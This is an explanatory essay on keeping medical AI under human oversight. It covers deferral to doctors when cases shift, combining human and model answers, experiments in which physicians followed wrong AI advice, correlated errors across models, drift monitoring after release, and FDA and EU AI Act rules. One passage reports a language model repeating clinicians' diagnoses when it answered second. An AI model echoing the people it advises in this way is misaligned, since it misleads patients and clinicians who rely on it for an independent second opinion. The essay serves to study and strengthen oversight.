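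With a cut-off of 15%, a skin lesion that the program rates as 55% likely to be a melanoma and 40% likely to be a harmless mole would have both diagnoses on its list and go to a doctor. The true diagnosis will be on the list 90% of the time, provided new patients resemble those in the first step. But if a patient has a condition that the program never trained on, the true diagnosis cannot be on the list. The program may still rate the lesion as 97% likely to be a harmless mole, which leaves only that diagnosis on the list, so no doctor sees the case.

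*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this problem in models that read satellite images. A model's confidence helped to separate its right answers from its wrong ones on clean images, but it was no longer a reliable guide to when to defer once the images had cloud, blur or similar faults. On average, the model was confidently wrong on 9.9% of the test images even though the fault had greatly changed its internal representation of the image.

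Some systems learn from past cases when to defer to a human expert, including from cases that show where the expert tends to be right. These systems can have the same weakness. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested two of them on blurred and noisy images unlike those in training. One sometimes deferred fewer cases after the researchers lowered the penalty for deferring, and the other did badly on noisy images.

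The accuracy of the person who receives the case may also have changed. Mou (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, built a system that tracks an expert's recent results and sends fewer cases to someone whose accuracy is falling. It adapted better than earlier methods in tests on pictures, medical diagnosis and hate speech. But it relies on recent results, which may reveal little about how a doctor would handle a new disease.

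### Combining people and models when conditions change

Instead of choosing between a doctor and a program, a hospital can combine their answers. In the method of Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, a person lists the possible answers, and the program removes the unlikely ones and adds any that the person may have missed. It uses one threshold for removing answers and another for adding them, and updates them as cases arrive. If the person's list included the true answer, the removal threshold changes as follows:

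new threshold = old threshold + η × (m − ε)

Here m is 1 if the program wrongly removed the true answer and 0 if it kept it, ε is the target rate for such errors, and η sets the size of each step. A higher threshold makes the program keep more answers. With ε at 5% and η at 0.1, each error raises the threshold by 0.095 and each success lowers it by 0.005, so the changes cancel out when one case in 20 is an error.

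Noorani and colleagues prove that the error rate approaches the target no matter how the cases change. With these settings, it must be within about 11 percentage points of the target after 100 cases and within 1.1 points after 1,000. This guarantee covers only the average, so if 2% of the cases were a new disease, the program could remove the right diagnosis in every one of them and still meet the 5% target. The method also needs the true answer after every case, which a breast-screening clinic may not have for years.

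In tests, results under fixed thresholds drifted from their targets when pictures became clearer or people began to list more answers, while results under updated thresholds stayed close. A medical test used synthetic patient records, presented in order of age, and a rule-based program in place of a doctor. The combined lists contained the true diagnosis more often than the program's lists and were shorter than GPT-5's own lists at the same accuracy.

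*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, July 2026) shows how a combination of human and AI forecasts that works on familiar topics can fail on a new one. Byun and Wilder used human and AI forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. They fitted a weighted sum of the two forecasts on every topic but one, then applied it to the topic they had left out. For comparison, they also fitted a formula to that topic's own data.

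The transferred formula's squared error was about six times the local formula's on attitudes to immigration, and nearly seven times on race and ethnicity. It did no worse than the local formula on gender norms and transgender rights. In a separate collection of forecasting questions, it did better than the local formula on questions about prices, perhaps because it had more data to learn from. A user can check how the human and AI forecasts move together without knowing the outcomes, but Byun and Wilder found that changes in this did not reliably show where the formula would fail.

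One paper proves that someone who is unsure how good a model is can still safely gain from it if its errors tend to go in the opposite direction to their own. In the paper's data, the models' errors and people's errors mostly went in the same direction, with correlations of 0.96 for the forecasting questions and 0.22 for the experiments. Of the 12 combinations of task and instructions tried to make the models err differently from people, only one turned the correlation negative.

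### Do people catch a system's errors?

Letting a doctor override a program protects patients only if the doctor notices when the program is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026) tested this with practising physicians, who decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, and the physicians could have discovered this because they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

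| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovered with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

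In the second experiment the drug had no effect, yet the physicians rated it as moderately effective or better. Their own treatment choices made its lack of effect harder to see. On average, they left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that such patients recovered just as often without the drug. A doctor who follows a wrong classification may therefore never see the cases that would show it is wrong.

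The task was artificial. The physicians had no medical history or test results to compare with the label, and nobody told them whether the AI system had been validated. In practice, doctors usually know more about a patient, though they also have to remember outcomes that are spread over months.

An AI's errors in reading images can be just as hard to resist. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

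Neither training nor an explanation seems to prevent a model's wrong advice from misleading physicians. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had received 20 hours of training in using AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased response from a model often kept their first answer or changed it for a worse one, and seeing the model's written reasoning did not help. This second study comes closer to testing new kinds of cases because the diseases were rare, but its estimates are very imprecise.

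People overseeing a system may fail to step in when it is most wrong, which is when they are most needed. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to correct its least accurate recommendations, and that their corrections lowered accuracy overall. But these monitors were not experts and had only the information that the algorithm had, so its mistakes were hard for them to spot.

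Some professionals are not easily swayed by a model's score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They showed admissions officers a score from one of two models, chosen at random. The models were equally accurate but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Applicants were not noticeably more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score. This protected applicants from the arbitrary choice of model, but officers who pay little attention to a score will also miss its useful warnings.

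Lee and colleagues also describe a study of child-welfare hotlines by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Staff there were less likely to follow a risk score when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *Discretion in the Loop* estimates that college advisers plausibly used information the algorithm lacked in two out of three interventions. The hotline staff, advisers and admissions officers all had their own information about each person, while the physicians judging the fictitious drug had little besides the label and the outcomes. That probably explains much of the difference, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

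### Judging before seeing the answer

Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's. The model should also answer before it is shown the clinician's judgment, because a model that repeats the clinician's diagnoses provides little of a second opinion. They cite a trial by Everett and colleagues in which a language model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first.

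Having the doctor judge first takes more work, because a doctor has to assess every case, and it still fails when the doctor and the model make the same mistake. Amoei and colleagues therefore want each hospital to measure how often the two are wrong on the same case before adopting a model. In their invented audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5%, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), so they share about twice as many errors as chance would produce.

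They suggest rejecting a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times the chance level. But at these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could run the larger audit, so most would do better to use the overlap to find risky groups of patients than to decide whether to reject a model.

Recording a judgment first also keeps doctors in practice, and some evidence suggests they need it. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the loss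 of skill is real, it undermines deferral, because the cases that are hardest for the program go to doctors who are out of practice.

### When many clinics share one model

Suppose two independent doctors each have a 20% chance of missing a new form of a disease. Both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If two clinics use the same model, and it has a 20% chance of being unable to detect the new form, both will miss it 20% of the time. With ten clinics, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million for independent doctors and still 20% for the shared model.

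The average patient is no worse off, since the chance of a miss is 20% either way. But a patient who seeks a second opinion at another clinic gains nothing, and no clinic is likely to find the disease and warn the others. Once someone does discover the fault, though, one update can fix it everywhere.

Most pairs fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

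chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both error rates are 20%, the chance that both are wrong is 4% if ρ is 0, 12% if it is 0.5 and 20% if it is 1.

Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

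*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, so no vote among them could have answered those correctly. That rate is more than twice what the correlations between pairs would predict, although it rests on only 17 problems.

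Voting among models can even make results worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that on each of the 15 most dangerous questions, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error.

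*LiveMedBench* (2026) concludes the opposite, that models fail on different medical cases. It compared each model's 100 worst cases and found similarities below 0.4, where 1 means identical lists. But two models with a similarity just under 0.4 would share about 57 of their 100 worst cases, so the result is weak evidence that models fail on different cases.

A doctor is probably a better check on a model than another model is. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than different models' errors differed from each other.

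### Monitoring after release

A hospital using a program can watch for drift, a gradual or sudden change in the program's cases or accuracy. The quickest signs are changes in the patients, the program's scores, the share of patients it flags, and how often doctors disagree with it. None of these alone shows that the program has got worse.

Outcomes are better evidence, but if the program wrongly clears a patient, the error may stay hidden until the patient falls ill. Random checks can find some of these errors sooner. Suppose 0.5% of the patients that a program clears are ill, and doctors thoroughly re-examine 500 of them. On average, they will find two or three ill patients. If they treat six or more as a warning, about 4% of such checks will produce a false alarm. If the share of cleared patients who are ill triples, a check will detect the change about three-quarters of the time. Such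 a check would usually miss a new disease that affects one patient in 1,000, so the hospital also needs to investigate individual cases where the doctor and the program disagree.

The prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose a program flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent half of those illnesses. The records show that 20 of the flagged patients became ill, so 80 of the alerts look like false alarms when only 60 were. If developers retrain the program on these records without accounting for the treatment, the new version will underestimate such patients' risk, the same error that the pneumonia network made about asthma. Using a result that treatment can't alter, such as a biopsy taken beforehand, avoids the problem. Otherwise the hospital has to record who was treated because of an alert and estimate what would have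 happened without the treatment.

Amoei and colleagues add that a model can become more accurate on average but less useful to doctors if its remaining errors shift to cases that doctors also get wrong. They recommend repeating the overlap audit after every major update and naming people with the authority to pause the system.

### What regulators require

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They generally need the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, unless the change is covered by a predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorises this plan in advance, and it sets out how the manufacturer will modify and test the device. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends monitoring how AI devices perform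 after release, but guidance does not bind manufacturers, and Amoei and colleagues still cited it as a draft in October 2026.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further for high-risk systems, which include many medical programs. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it, and if they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider described the change in the original assessment. These rules were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so hospitals should check which date now applies.

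The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and to help those people stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. The experiments with physicians suggest that awareness will not be enough. A hospital could go beyond these rules by occasionally running training exercises, with no real patients, in which some of the AI's answers are deliberately wrong, and counting how many of the errors its doctors catch.
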